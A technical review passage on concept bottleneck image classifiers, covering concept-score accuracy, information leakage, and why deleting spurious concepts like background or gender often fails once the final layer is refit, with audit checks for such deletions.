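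### Comparing scores with human labels

A more complete test compares concept scores with human labels on every image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole et al., 2025) reports such a test. Every model was given the same list of concepts, which already had human labels, instead of a list written by a language model. The study therefore tested only the scores, under better conditions than a developer usually has.

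The researchers used three data sets: computer-generated scenes of simple shapes (42 concepts), CelebA faces (39 concepts, with gender as the class) and CUB birds (112 concepts). They first checked the labels that the image-text models supply for training. On CUB, CLIP's labels had a precision of 0.53 (about half the concepts it marked as present were there) and a recall of 0.58 (it marked a little over half the concepts that were there). CLIP did slightly better on the faces, but on the shapes both figures were only about 0.3. Grounding DINO scored 0.97 and 0.90 on CUB but no better than CLIP on the faces, so the best source of labels depends on the data.

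They then trained the models and measured concept AUC, which measures how well a concept's score ranks images with the concept above images without it. The table compares concept AUC with F1 for the class prediction. VLG-CBM is the design that learns from Grounding DINO's labels.

| Model | Concept AUC: shapes | Faces | Birds | Class F1: shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
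| Label-free CBM | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| LaBo | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

On the usual scale, an AUC of 0.25 would mean that the neurons tend to score images without the concept higher than images with it. That is implausible for so many models, so the figures are safer for comparing models than for judging any of them against chance. Label-free CBM's concept scores were much less accurate than those of the CBM with human labels, but it classified birds about as well and faces better.

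High class accuracy is therefore no evidence that the neurons detect the concepts they are named after. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet with random strings of letters as concept names.

Debole and colleagues also measured disentanglement, which is high when each neuron carries information about only one concept. They trained a random forest to predict the human labels from the concept scores and recorded how much each score contributed to predicting each label. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of neuron $i$'s contribution that goes to concept $j$, and there are $k$ concepts, the neuron's disentanglement is

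$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij}.$$

This score is 1 if the neuron helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. On the birds, the CBM with human labels averaged 0.75, VLG-CBM 0.60, Label-free CBM 0.19 and LaBo 0.18. A neuron whose contribution was spread evenly over $n$ of the 112 concepts would score $1 - \log_{112} n$, so 0.75 corresponds to about three concepts and 0.19 to about 46. These counts are only rough, because real neurons don't spread their information evenly and some bird features naturally go together. Still, deleting a neuron that scores as low as Label-free CBM's average removes much more than one concept.

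A last measure looks for leakage. It ranks the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the class and trains one classifier on the first $\ell$ human labels and another on the first $\ell$ concept scores. If the scores predict the class better than the labels do, they must contain something that the labels don't. With $\text{gap}_\ell$ as the difference in F1, the leakage is

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0),$$

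where $Z$ rescales the result so that the maximum is 1. Label-free CBM scored 0.64 on the shapes and 0.53 on the faces, compared with 0.18 and 0.41 for the CBM with human labels. On the birds, it scored just 0.01.

### Human labels can also describe the class

The low leakage on the birds may be due more to the labels than to the models. Koh and colleagues set the 112 CUB concepts by majority vote, so every image of a species has the same labels, whatever the photograph shows. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that these labels identify the species. Debole and colleagues probably used these labels, since they used the same 112 concepts. If so, the true labels already identified the class, and the concept scores could add little information about it.

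Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels agreed with the original labels for each photograph only about 82% of the time. The labels can differ because a bird's legs may be hidden or a female may lack the male's colours. A CBM that detected only visible features should therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, but CBMs trained on those labels matched them about 95% of the time. They did so by recognising the species and predicting its typical features, much as CLIP did with the wingtips.

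Saralajew and colleagues tested what concept scores depend on by blurring the body part that a concept describes. They used a concept embedding model (CEM), a kind of CBM that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concept score fell by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random region. Blurring the body part also changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model did use that part, even though the concept scores barely changed.

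Another CBM from the same study computes each score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Its scores fell much more when the part a concept describes was blurred, by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when trained on species-level labels, it often used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail, since the head is a good clue to the species. Blurring the head lowered its scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135. Training on labels for each photograph made it rely less on the head.

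These models learned from human labels, not from CLIP. For CBMs with language-generated concepts, Saralajew and colleagues cite Jeon and colleagues, who deleted the image region that showed a concept and found that Label-free CBM concept scores kept 87–90% of their value. How serious this is depends on the baseline of the scale, because a large part of a raw score can be the same for every image. The finding is still consistent with the results of Kazmierczak and colleagues.

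### Is a rough match good enough for deletion?

A neuron can help a classifier without detecting exactly the concept it is named after. If the "hooked beak" score is high for every gull, including gulls that face away from the camera, the score is still good evidence that the bird is a waterbird. Saralajew and colleagues accept that extra information in the concept scores can be harmless, or even necessary when the concept list is too short to identify the class.

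This defence works for prediction but not for correcting scores by hand. The final layer is trained on the neuron's actual outputs. If the "hooked beak" score tracks the species, an expert who lowers it because the beak is hidden also makes the model less likely to predict a gull. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives some support for this worry. In its experiments on an artificial task about robots, corrections made most models more accurate when the concepts were known or discovered, but could make them less accurate when the concepts were automatically generated.

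Deletion is less demanding in one respect, because the user doesn't need to supply a correct value. The "beach" neuron doesn't have to detect beaches exactly, as long as it carries most of the unwanted information about the background and little that is useful about the bird. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose each concept score, measured from its average, is

$$s_i = a_i B + b_i O,$$

where $B$ is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and $O$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. A perfect "beach" neuron would have $b_i = 0$, and a perfect "webbed feet" neuron would have $a_i = 0$. If $w_i$ is the weight in favour of "waterbird" over "landbird", the total evidence is

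$$\Big(\sum_i w_i a_i\Big) B + \Big(\sum_i w_i b_i\Big) O.$$

When the bird and the background indicate different classes, the model is right only if the second sum is larger than the first. The table uses invented values.

| Neuron | Weight $w$ | Background $a$ | Bird $b$ | $wa$ | $wb$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beach" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| "webbed feet" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
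| "hooked beak" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| All three | | | | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| After deleting "beach" | | | | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Deleting "beach" removes 72% of the background's influence, yet the model still misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Two errors combine to cause this:

- **Background information remains elsewhere.** "Webbed feet" also responds to water. If it responded only to the bird, the bird would outweigh the background after the deletion by 0.17 to 0.01.
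- **Useful information is lost.** "Beach" also responded to waterbirds and supplied more than half of the evidence about the bird. If the user could have kept that part, the bird would outweigh the background by 0.41 to 0.19.

Fixing either error would be enough in this example, but deletion can't fix either. Rescaling the remaining weights doesn't help, because it multiplies 0.19 and 0.17 by the same number.

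The deletion experiment by Rao and colleagues shows signs of both errors. Even with only the bird concepts left, their model was about 20 points more accurate on waterbirds pictured on water than on land, so the "gull" and "ducks" neurons probably still responded to the background. The deleted concepts also carried some information about the birds. Both errors were small enough that deletion still helped.

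A user can estimate the size of the errors before deleting anything. This requires images of each bird type on each background, but no concept labels. The difference in a neuron's average score between water and land backgrounds for the same bird type gives $2a_i$, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives $2b_i$. Images with the usual mix of birds and backgrounds are unsuitable, as the *SwordBench* experiments showed.

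## Why can deleted information survive in the remaining concepts?

Deleting a concept removes one number from the final layer's input, but the final layer can often compute the same information from the remaining numbers. A weighted sum of several scores, each slightly affected by the background, can recover that information even if no remaining concept represents the background. Refitting the final layer can create such a sum, but pruning can't, because it leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged.

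### Two linear layers act as one

In Label-free CBM, LaBo and the CLIP version of Post-hoc CBM, both the concept layer and the final layer are linear. Apart from constants, the class scores are

$$W_F W_C\,\phi(x),$$

and the product of the two matrices is just another matrix. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem, because such a model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier that has no concepts. This explains why random strings worked as concept names in their tests. Terms from Roman law worked too.

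The concept layer does set one limit. A class score can depend only on directions in feature space that are weighted sums of the rows of $W_C$. The set of all such sums is the span of the rows. Suppose a direction $b$ encodes the background, so that $b^\top\phi(x)$ is high for water and low for land. Deleting "beach" removes one row. If the remaining rows $c_i$ still span $b$, there are weights $a_i$ for which

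$$\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} a_i c_i = b, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} a_i s_i(x) = b^\top\phi(x)$$

for every image. A refit can then rebuild any linear use of the background that the model made before the deletion.

Standardising the scores doesn't prevent this, because the final layer's weights and constants can compensate for the rescaling and the shift. LaBo's softmax is more restrictive because it allows no negative weights, but a prediction depends on the differences between the classes' weights, which can still be negative.

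### An example with two concepts

Let $t$ be what the backbone's features register about the bird, with +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Let $z$ be what they register about the background, with +1 for water and −1 for land. After a user deletes "beach", two concepts remain, "webbed feet" ($s_1$) and "hooked beak" ($s_2$):

$$s_1 = 0.6t + 0.5z, \qquad s_2 = 0.8t - 0.2z.$$

Both scores mostly follow the bird. But four times the first minus three times the second is $2.4t + 2.0z - 2.4t + 0.6z$. The bird cancels out, which leaves

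$$\frac{4s_1 - 3s_2}{2.6} = z.$$

The final layer can therefore recover the background exactly, although neither concept is named after it.

The same two scores also give the bird, since $(2s_1 + 5s_2)/5.2 = t$. Which of the two a refit uses depends on the training data. If $t$ always matched the class label, the refit would have no reason to use $z$. But suppose $t$ matches the label in 90% of training images and $z$ matches it in 95%, with independent errors and equally common classes. The best evidence for "waterbird" is then

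$$\ln\!\frac{0.90}{0.10}\,t + \ln\!\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,z \;\approx\; 2.20\,t + 2.94\,z \;\approx\; 5.37\,s_1 - 1.28\,s_2 .$$

When the bird and the background point to different classes, the model's prediction follows the background. Someone reading the weights would see only two features of birds. The only sign that the model uses the background is that "hooked beak" counts against "waterbird", even though waterbirds score higher on it.

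Real scores also vary for other reasons, so $z$ can rarely be recovered exactly. If both scores had independent errors of size $\sigma$, the recovered $z$ would have an error of about $1.9\sigma$. Additional concepts that respond to the background can reduce this error.

Training doesn't stop a concept score from including information beyond its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) describe this problem for CBMs with human labels in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Training makes each concept's representation include the information needed to predict that concept (sufficiency), but doesn't make it exclude all other information (minimality). In a language-generated CBM, the CLIP scores used as training targets may already contain this other information.

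### How many concepts are enough?

The span depends on how the number of concepts compares with the number of backbone features. The LaBo rows below are based on its default of 50 concepts per class.

| Model | Concepts | Backbone features |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 211 | 512 |
| Label-free CBM, Places365 | 2,202 | 2,048 |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 |
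| LaBo, two classes | 100 | 768 |
| LaBo, CUB | 10,000 | 768 |

The concept layer spans the whole feature space if it has at least as many independent rows as there are features. When the concept list is much longer than the number of features, a model refit after deleting one concept can usually still use all the information it could use before. In the ImageNet model, if every set of 2,048 rows were independent, a user would have to delete 2,458 concepts before the remaining rows failed to span the space. Real concept lists contain near-duplicates, so the true number may be lower.

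Background information can survive even in a short list of concepts, because the remaining rows only need to span the direction that encodes it. Two concepts were enough in the example above.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how much a bottleneck can pass on even when its concept neurons have random weights and no training. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The $d$ backbone features have a positive definite covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which means that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.
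- Each entry of the $k \times d$ matrix $W_C$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.
- The final layer is linear and can put any weight on every concept.

Take any linear classifier that reads the features directly, with weights $w$. For each random $W_C$, choose the final layer that best reproduces this classifier's output. The expected squared error $E(k)$ then satisfies

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2, & k < d,\\[2mm] 0, & k \ge d, \end{cases}$$

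where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

In the proof, the rows of a random $W_C$ span a random $k$-dimensional subspace of the feature space, and on average a fraction $1 - k/d$ of the squared length of $w$ lies outside it. The factor $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how much the part outside the subspace can change the output. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the rows span the whole space with probability one, so no part of $w$ lies outside their span.

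A random bottleneck of the same size as the one Label-free CBM uses on CUB would keep 211/512, or 41%, of the squared length of any fixed direction on average. Trained concept neurons aren't random, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly. If several are named after scenery, they probably capture more of the background than random ones would. The result for $k \ge d$ holds for any concept layer, random or trained, whose rows span the feature space.

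### What a sparse final layer changes

The theorem allows the final layer to use every concept, but Label-free CBM gives each class only 25 to 35 nonzero weights. To compare models at the same sparsity, Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_F \rVert_0}{C},$$

where $\lVert W_F \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights in the final layer and $C$ is the number of classes. They tested bottlenecks with random weights alongside trained ones. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 and, after the slash, the average over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

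| Data set and backbone | Random weights | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% / 77.45% | 84.05% / 85.43% | 88.55% / 88.63% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% / 40.13% | 31.35% / 52.70% | 60.38% / 66.03% |
| CUB, network trained on CUB | 68.91% / 73.44% | 53.51% / 69.11% | 75.79% / 75.82% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.49% / 61.97% | 60.30% / 67.92% | 73.15% / 73.98% |

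Sparsity lowers the accuracy of the random bottlenecks, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a small NEC helps to control leakage, but it doesn't eliminate it. With a backbone trained on the 200 bird species, five random neurons per class gave 68.91% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing and 53.51% for Label-free CBM. That backbone's features probably separate the species so well that even random combinations of them can identify a bird's species. Waterbirds has only two classes and one main spurious attribute, so a few concepts per class could carry information about the background there too.

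Even with a limit of 30 concepts per class, a refit after a deletion can choose from the whole list, including concepts that had no weight before.

The penalty on large weights affects how the background is likely to return. In the two-concept example, rebuilding $z$ takes weights of about 1.54 and −1.15, a total of 2.69 in absolute value. If the list also contained "lake" with a score of exactly $z$, a single weight of 1 would be enough. A sparse refit therefore tends to use a close substitute rather than a combination of bird features. This helps the user, who can recognise "lake" in the weights and delete it as well.

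Reading only the largest weights can miss much of what determines a model's predictions. Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights per class in models trained on CUB and set the rest to zero. This changed 49.21% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81.40% of LaBo's. It changed only 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained to an NEC of 5.

### Random names

The random bottlenecks in the theorem have untrained neurons. A different test keeps the training but replaces the concept names with nonsense. If accuracy stays high, the scores must carry information unrelated to the names.

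In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced every concept VLG-CBM used on CUB with "bird" and a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". Including "bird" made the object detector that labels the training images more likely to find a match in some of them.

Sparsity here is the number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score, averaged over classes and images. With random names, VLG-CBM came close to the ordinary network's accuracy of 76.67% using an average of about 1.5 concepts. A small number of effective concepts (NEC) would not have revealed the problem, because the model needed so few concepts.

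Deleted information can survive because of a labelling rule used by both VLG-CBM and the method of Li and Huai. The detector checks for a phrase only in images of the classes whose list contains it. Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list for the groove-billed ani and no other species. The detector may find a "bird pizza" in some photographs of anis, but every photograph of another species gets the label "absent" without a check. The easiest way for a neuron to predict these labels is to recognise anis, and one such neuron per species is enough to classify the birds.

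De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search every image for every phrase. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names, though real names gave slightly higher accuracy when the model used few concepts. They also ran the random-name test on their own model, which takes its concepts from units inside a trained network. Real names gave clearly higher accuracy at three to five concepts per prediction, but the two were about equal at ten or more.

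This labelling rule could also make deletion ineffective. Suppose someone trained VLG-CBM on Waterbirds with "beach", "webbed feet" and "hooked beak" on the waterbird list only. All three neurons would learn from labels that are positive only for waterbirds, 95% of which are on water. Each neuron might become a detector of waterbirds on water, so deleting "beach" would leave two neurons that detect the same thing. De Santis and colleagues tested species rather than backgrounds, so this remains a prediction.

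### Leakage and honest correlation

Information about the background can also remain when every neuron detects only the concept it is named after. Suppose a "webbed feet" neuron is perfectly accurate, and webbed feet are visible on every waterbird and no landbird in the photographs. In the Waterbirds training set, the background would then be water in 95% of the images with webbed feet and in 5% of those without. The neuron's score would therefore predict the background well, even though the neuron doesn't respond to water.

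Mutual information, written $I$, measures such a link by how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Before we see the score, the uncertainty about the background is 0.82 bits. Knowing whether the bird has webbed feet reduces it by 0.54 bits. This is genuine correlation, because it comes from the link between birds and backgrounds in the data.

Leakage is whatever a score tells beyond that. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes between leakage about another concept and leakage about the class. With $C_i$ as the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ as its learned representation and $Y$ as the class, the conditions are

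$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Comparing a concept's score with its true value removes the correlation that comes from the concept itself. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives an example of leakage in which a "young" score also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

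On the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds, so the perfect "webbed feet" score gives no information about the scenery. It stays high for a gull in a forest, and the final layer can rely on it. A leaky score also responds to water, so it falls when the gull is in a forest, and the model is more likely to misclassify the bird.

A perfect "lake" neuron has no leakage either, so a leakage score of zero doesn't rule out that the model can still use the background after a user deletes "beach".

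A low score can also have an unrelated cause. *Measuring What Matters* reports how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the class than their true values do. An ordinary CBM scored 0.0523 and a design called ECBM scored 0.0017, but ECBM's score was so low because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Such measures also need the true value of each concept, which isn't available for a CBM whose concepts a language model wrote.

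Changing the background in bird photographs can test whether the bird concepts carry background information. Srivastava and colleagues trained a VLG-CBM to recognise the species in CUB, using visual features that a language model listed for each bird, then tested it on Waterbirds images, which have altered backgrounds. Its accuracy fell from 75.79% to 69.83%, while the ordinary network's fell from 76.70% to the same 69.83%. If the concept neurons had responded only to the birds, new backgrounds should have made little difference. Some of the drop may come from the photo editing, which can leave unnatural edges around the birds.

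### Does rounding the scores remove the extra information?

The cancellation in the two-concept example depends on exact values. If the model rounded each score to "present" or "absent" at zero, both scores would depend only on $t$ in all four combinations of bird and background, and the information about $z$ would be lost. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar effect on artificial data in which the true concepts contain no information about the class. A CBM with continuous scores still reached high accuracy, which must have come from leakage. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

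Rounding helps less when there are many concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained CBMs on the 112 CUB concepts, using labels for each photograph, and then predicted the species from the concept scores alone. Accuracy was 57.16% with continuous scores and 52.06% after rounding. The best classifier they trained on the human labels reached only 37.5%. Those labels are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, but most of the accuracy above it remained after rounding.

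In a related experiment with labels for each species, limiting each score to patches of 33 by 33 pixels reduced accuracy from 72% to 43%. Most of the surplus therefore came from outside the patch, though probably more from other parts of the bird than from the scenery, because the photographs were cropped to the bird. Rounding can't remove real correlations either, since a rounded "lake" score still indicates a lake.

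### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are usually incomplete, which means they leave out some of the information an image contains about its class. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", for example, a model that uses only the true values of the listed concepts may fail to recognise reptiles. A little extra information in the other concepts' scores can fill this gap. He considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. He accepts that leakage may help a model learn spurious shortcuts, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

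A user who deletes a spurious concept makes the list incomplete on purpose. The background does help to predict the class on the training images, so a refit can reduce its error by recovering the background from the other scores, just as it would recover the missing "scales". The training error can fall in both cases, even though the user wants only the "scales" recovered.

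## How much of the deleted information remains or returns in practice?

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) deleted concepts linked to gender from a classifier of everyday activities. The classifier became slightly fairer when they left the other weights unchanged, but no fairer when they retrained it without those concepts. This is direct evidence that retraining can bring back deleted information.

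### Gender as a spurious attribute

ImSitu is a collection of photographs labelled with the main activity, such as frying or pedalling, and with the people and things involved. Tong and colleagues kept the 200 most common activities and the images whose labels identify the person as male or female. This left 20,792 images, 51.9% of which show men. Individual activities are less balanced, and guessing the more common gender for each activity would be right for 61.5% of the images. Gender helps to predict the activity, but it is a spurious attribute here because frying an egg is the same activity whether a man or a woman does it.

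The classifier is a modified Label-free CBM. GPT-3 generated concepts from the usual three prompts about each activity, and filtering left 1,976 of them, mostly objects and places such as "beach", "scarf" and "makeup brush". CLIP supplies the concept scores directly, so training changes only the sparse final layer.

Tong and colleagues measured fairness by bias amplification, which compares how well two sets of activity labels predict gender:

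$$\text{bias amplification} = L(\hat{y}) - L(\tilde{y}).$$

$L$ is how accurately someone could guess the person's gender from the activity label alone. The labels $\hat{y}$ are the model's predictions, and $\tilde{y}$ are the true labels with random errors added until their F1 score matches the model's. The difference therefore measures how much of the link to gender comes from the model's particular mistakes rather than from the data or chance.

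A model that relies only on the spurious attribute can have a bias amplification below 10 points. For example, a classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on the Waterbirds training images (using accuracy in place of F1 for simplicity). Its predictions would always match the background, so $L(\hat{y})$ is 100%. Flipping a random 5% of the true labels gives labels that match the background in $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05$, or 90.5%, of images, so bias amplification is 9.5 points. On the test set, where the true labels are unrelated to the background, the same classifier's bias amplification would be 50 points. Figures from different data sets therefore aren't comparable.

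The CBM had an accuracy of 41.51% and a bias amplification of 8.19 points, compared with 44.10% and 8.68 points for an ordinary classifier trained on CLIP's features without concepts. The bottleneck therefore removed little of the bias, although most of its concepts are unrelated to gender.

One photograph of someone frying food suggests why. The concepts that contributed most to the correct prediction were sensible, such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the prediction changed to "cooking". A user who reads only the top of the list can miss many small influences that could carry information about gender.

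### What the deletions achieved

Tong and colleagues chose concepts to delete in two ways. In one, they trained the CBM to predict gender instead of the activity and took the 50 concepts with the largest weights. In the other, they had a language model rate how strongly each concept was associated with gender and took the 46 with the highest ratings.

Some of the gender predictor's top concepts are obviously related to gender, such as "a necktie" for men and "a blouse" for women. Others, such as "a football" and "a nurse", are associated with gender but also help to recognise an activity. The top ten for men also included "clay", "a mat" and "a chuck", and the top ten for women included "a dolly", "a goal" and "a mixer". A linear model can give a concept a large weight because its score cancels something unwanted in another score, so a large weight doesn't prove that CLIP's "clay" score on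 its own is closely related to gender.

Tong and colleagues found no improvement in fairness after deleting biased concepts and retraining, though they don't give the figure. They suggest that the retrained model used gender information from a different combination of concept scores. This fits the span argument, because the remaining concepts probably still far outnumbered the 512 features in this version of CLIP, so retraining could recover almost any linear function of those features.

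They then kept the original weights and set the scores of the deleted concepts to zero at test time. Bias amplification fell from the original 8.19 points by 0.5 points (about 6%) with the gender predictor's choices and by 0.3 points (about 4%) with the language model's. Accuracy fell by around 0.6 points.

Even these small gains are uncertain. Tong and colleagues averaged bias amplification over five runs but don't report the spread, and they didn't try deleting 50 concepts at random. They also say the concept scores range from about 0.1 to 0.25. If the model used the scores in that form, setting them to zero also removed their constant part, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

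### Remedies that reduced the bias further

One alternative was a top-k filter, which keeps the $k$ highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. It limits the number of concepts per image, whereas a sparse final layer limits the number per class. With $k = 30$, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% for a sparse model that used 31 concepts on average. The filter needs no gender labels and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and bias than sparsity did, but larger values of $k$ still increased both accuracy and bias.

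The other remedy was adversarial debiasing, in which a second model, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the classifier's output, while the final layer learns to predict the activity and to make the adversary fail. The method requires gender labels for the training images.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy, debiased | Bias amplification, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
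| CLIP without training | 30.74% | 7.12% | – | – |
| Classifier without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| CBM | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The best model combined the two remedies and reached 6.29 points. Tong and colleagues describe this as a 28% reduction, measured against the classifier without concepts. The reduction is 20% when measured against the same filtered CBM before debiasing.

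On the unfiltered CBM, debiasing reduced bias by 1.32 points and accuracy by 1.45 points. It removed more bias than deleting the gender predictor's 50 concepts did, but lost about as much accuracy per point of bias removed. The tradeoff was far better on the filtered CBM, where debiasing reduced bias by 1.55 points and accuracy by 0.66 points. Tong and colleagues recommend debiasing over deletion when the sensitive attribute is known and labelled.

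Debiasing also changes weights that a user would probably leave alone. For "frying", it reduced the contribution of "a kitchen timer", which also fits "cooking", but some of its largest changes were to concepts unrelated to frying.

### Two measures of leakage

Bias amplification looks at a model's predictions. Two other measures look at the concept scores themselves. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives formulas for both and credits them to Parisini and colleagues (2025). Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a score carries about the class:

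$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(s_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\}}{H(y)}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of concept $i$, $c_i$ is its true value, $y$ is the class, $I$ is mutual information, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the score. A value of 0.1 means that the score resolves an extra tenth of that uncertainty, beyond what the true concept would resolve. Interconcept leakage applies the same idea to two scores:

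$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(s_i; s_j) - I(c_i; c_j)\}}{\sqrt{H(s_i)\,H(s_j)}}.$$

It is positive when two concepts' scores share more information with each other than the true concepts do. For example, if the scores for "webbed feet" and "hooked beak" both rise near water, they would share information that the actual feet and beaks don't explain.

*Measuring What Matters* reports both measures, averaged over concepts or pairs, for four designs trained on its artificial robot task. The designs are an ordinary CBM; a CEM; the ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution; and the ECBM, which trains concept detection and class prediction together.

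| Measure | CBM | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-task leakage | 0.052 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.002 |
| Interconcept leakage | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run per design. The ECBM scores best of the four on these measures, but only because it bypasses its concepts, so deleting a concept might have no effect.

The measures can give very different results on different data. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, a jointly trained version of Label-free CBM that reads both text and images had a concept-task leakage of 0.388 on news articles with four topics, but 0.063 on 15 bird species from CUB. A model trained to lower this measure scored 0.005 on the news articles and 0.026 on CUB.

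The "true" concept values in that comparison were similarity scores from CLIP and a text model, so leakage meant information beyond CLIP's scores rather than beyond the concepts. By that standard, a bottleneck that uses the same CLIP scores directly, as LaBo does, would have no leakage, even if CLIP badly confused gulls with beaches.

### Why low leakage doesn't show that a deletion worked

After deleting "beach", a user wants to know whether the model can still use the background. Concept-task leakage doesn't measure this, because it concerns information about the class. A "hooked beak" score could have high leakage because it also responds to the bird's plumage, which would do no harm when the background changes. A neuron that detects "lake" perfectly carries information about the background, but this information doesn't count as leakage.

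Averaging can also hide a few pairs of scores that share information about the background, because a list of 1,976 concepts has almost two million pairs. Both measures use only one or two scores at a time, so they can miss information spread thinly over hundreds of scores, like the small contributions in the frying example.

*Measuring What Matters* includes a simpler test of whether the final layer depends on more than the content of the concepts. The test replaces each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer. For a Label-free CBM, a "yes" becomes a typical high score for that concept and a "no" becomes a typical low one. The answers stay the same, so a model that used only the answers should be unaffected.

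With concepts written by a language model, accuracy on the edited robots fell by 7.8 points. Supplying the correct answers lowered it by the same amount, so the drop apparently came from losing the exact scores rather than from wrong answers. Some of it may also have come from giving the final layer combinations of extreme scores that were absent from its training data.

The effect can be much larger on real photographs. When the benchmark's developers corrected every concept in a Label-free CBM for 25 CUB species, accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 44.5%. The same correction raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. These results come from a single run and don't show what the exact scores contained, but they suggest that the final layer relied heavily on small differences between scores, where information about a deleted concept could remain.

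### How to audit a deletion

Checking for the spurious attribute itself is more direct. This requires images for which the attribute is known, such as photographs labelled "water" or "land", but no concept labels. Six checks are useful, and a user who refits the final layer should repeat them afterwards.

One test is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the background from the remaining concept scores. The images should all show the same type of bird. Otherwise, on data like the Waterbirds training set, a probe could get the background right 95% of the time by recognising only the bird. If half the images show water and half show land, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and accuracy clearly above that on new images means that the scores still contain information about the background.

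A successful probe shows that a refit could use the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it now. In *Measuring What Matters*, the concept list covered only six of the ten types of robot foot, so none of the foot concepts applied to robots with the other four. A probe trained on robots with those four types could still tell from the CEM's concept vectors whether their feet were pointy or flat, with at least 99% accuracy, but the CEM's own class prediction made little use of this information. A probe trained on the six listed types was only 30% to 90% accurate on the other four, so a probe's accuracy also depends on its training images.

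The next check is to predict the spurious attribute from the model's outputs, again within one true class. If the class scores on waterbird images don't help predict whether the bird is on water, there is no sign that the model uses the background on those images. Tong and colleagues used a related measure, bias amplification. They also trained a gender predictor on the concept scores, but used it to choose concepts and don't report how well the remaining scores predicted gender.

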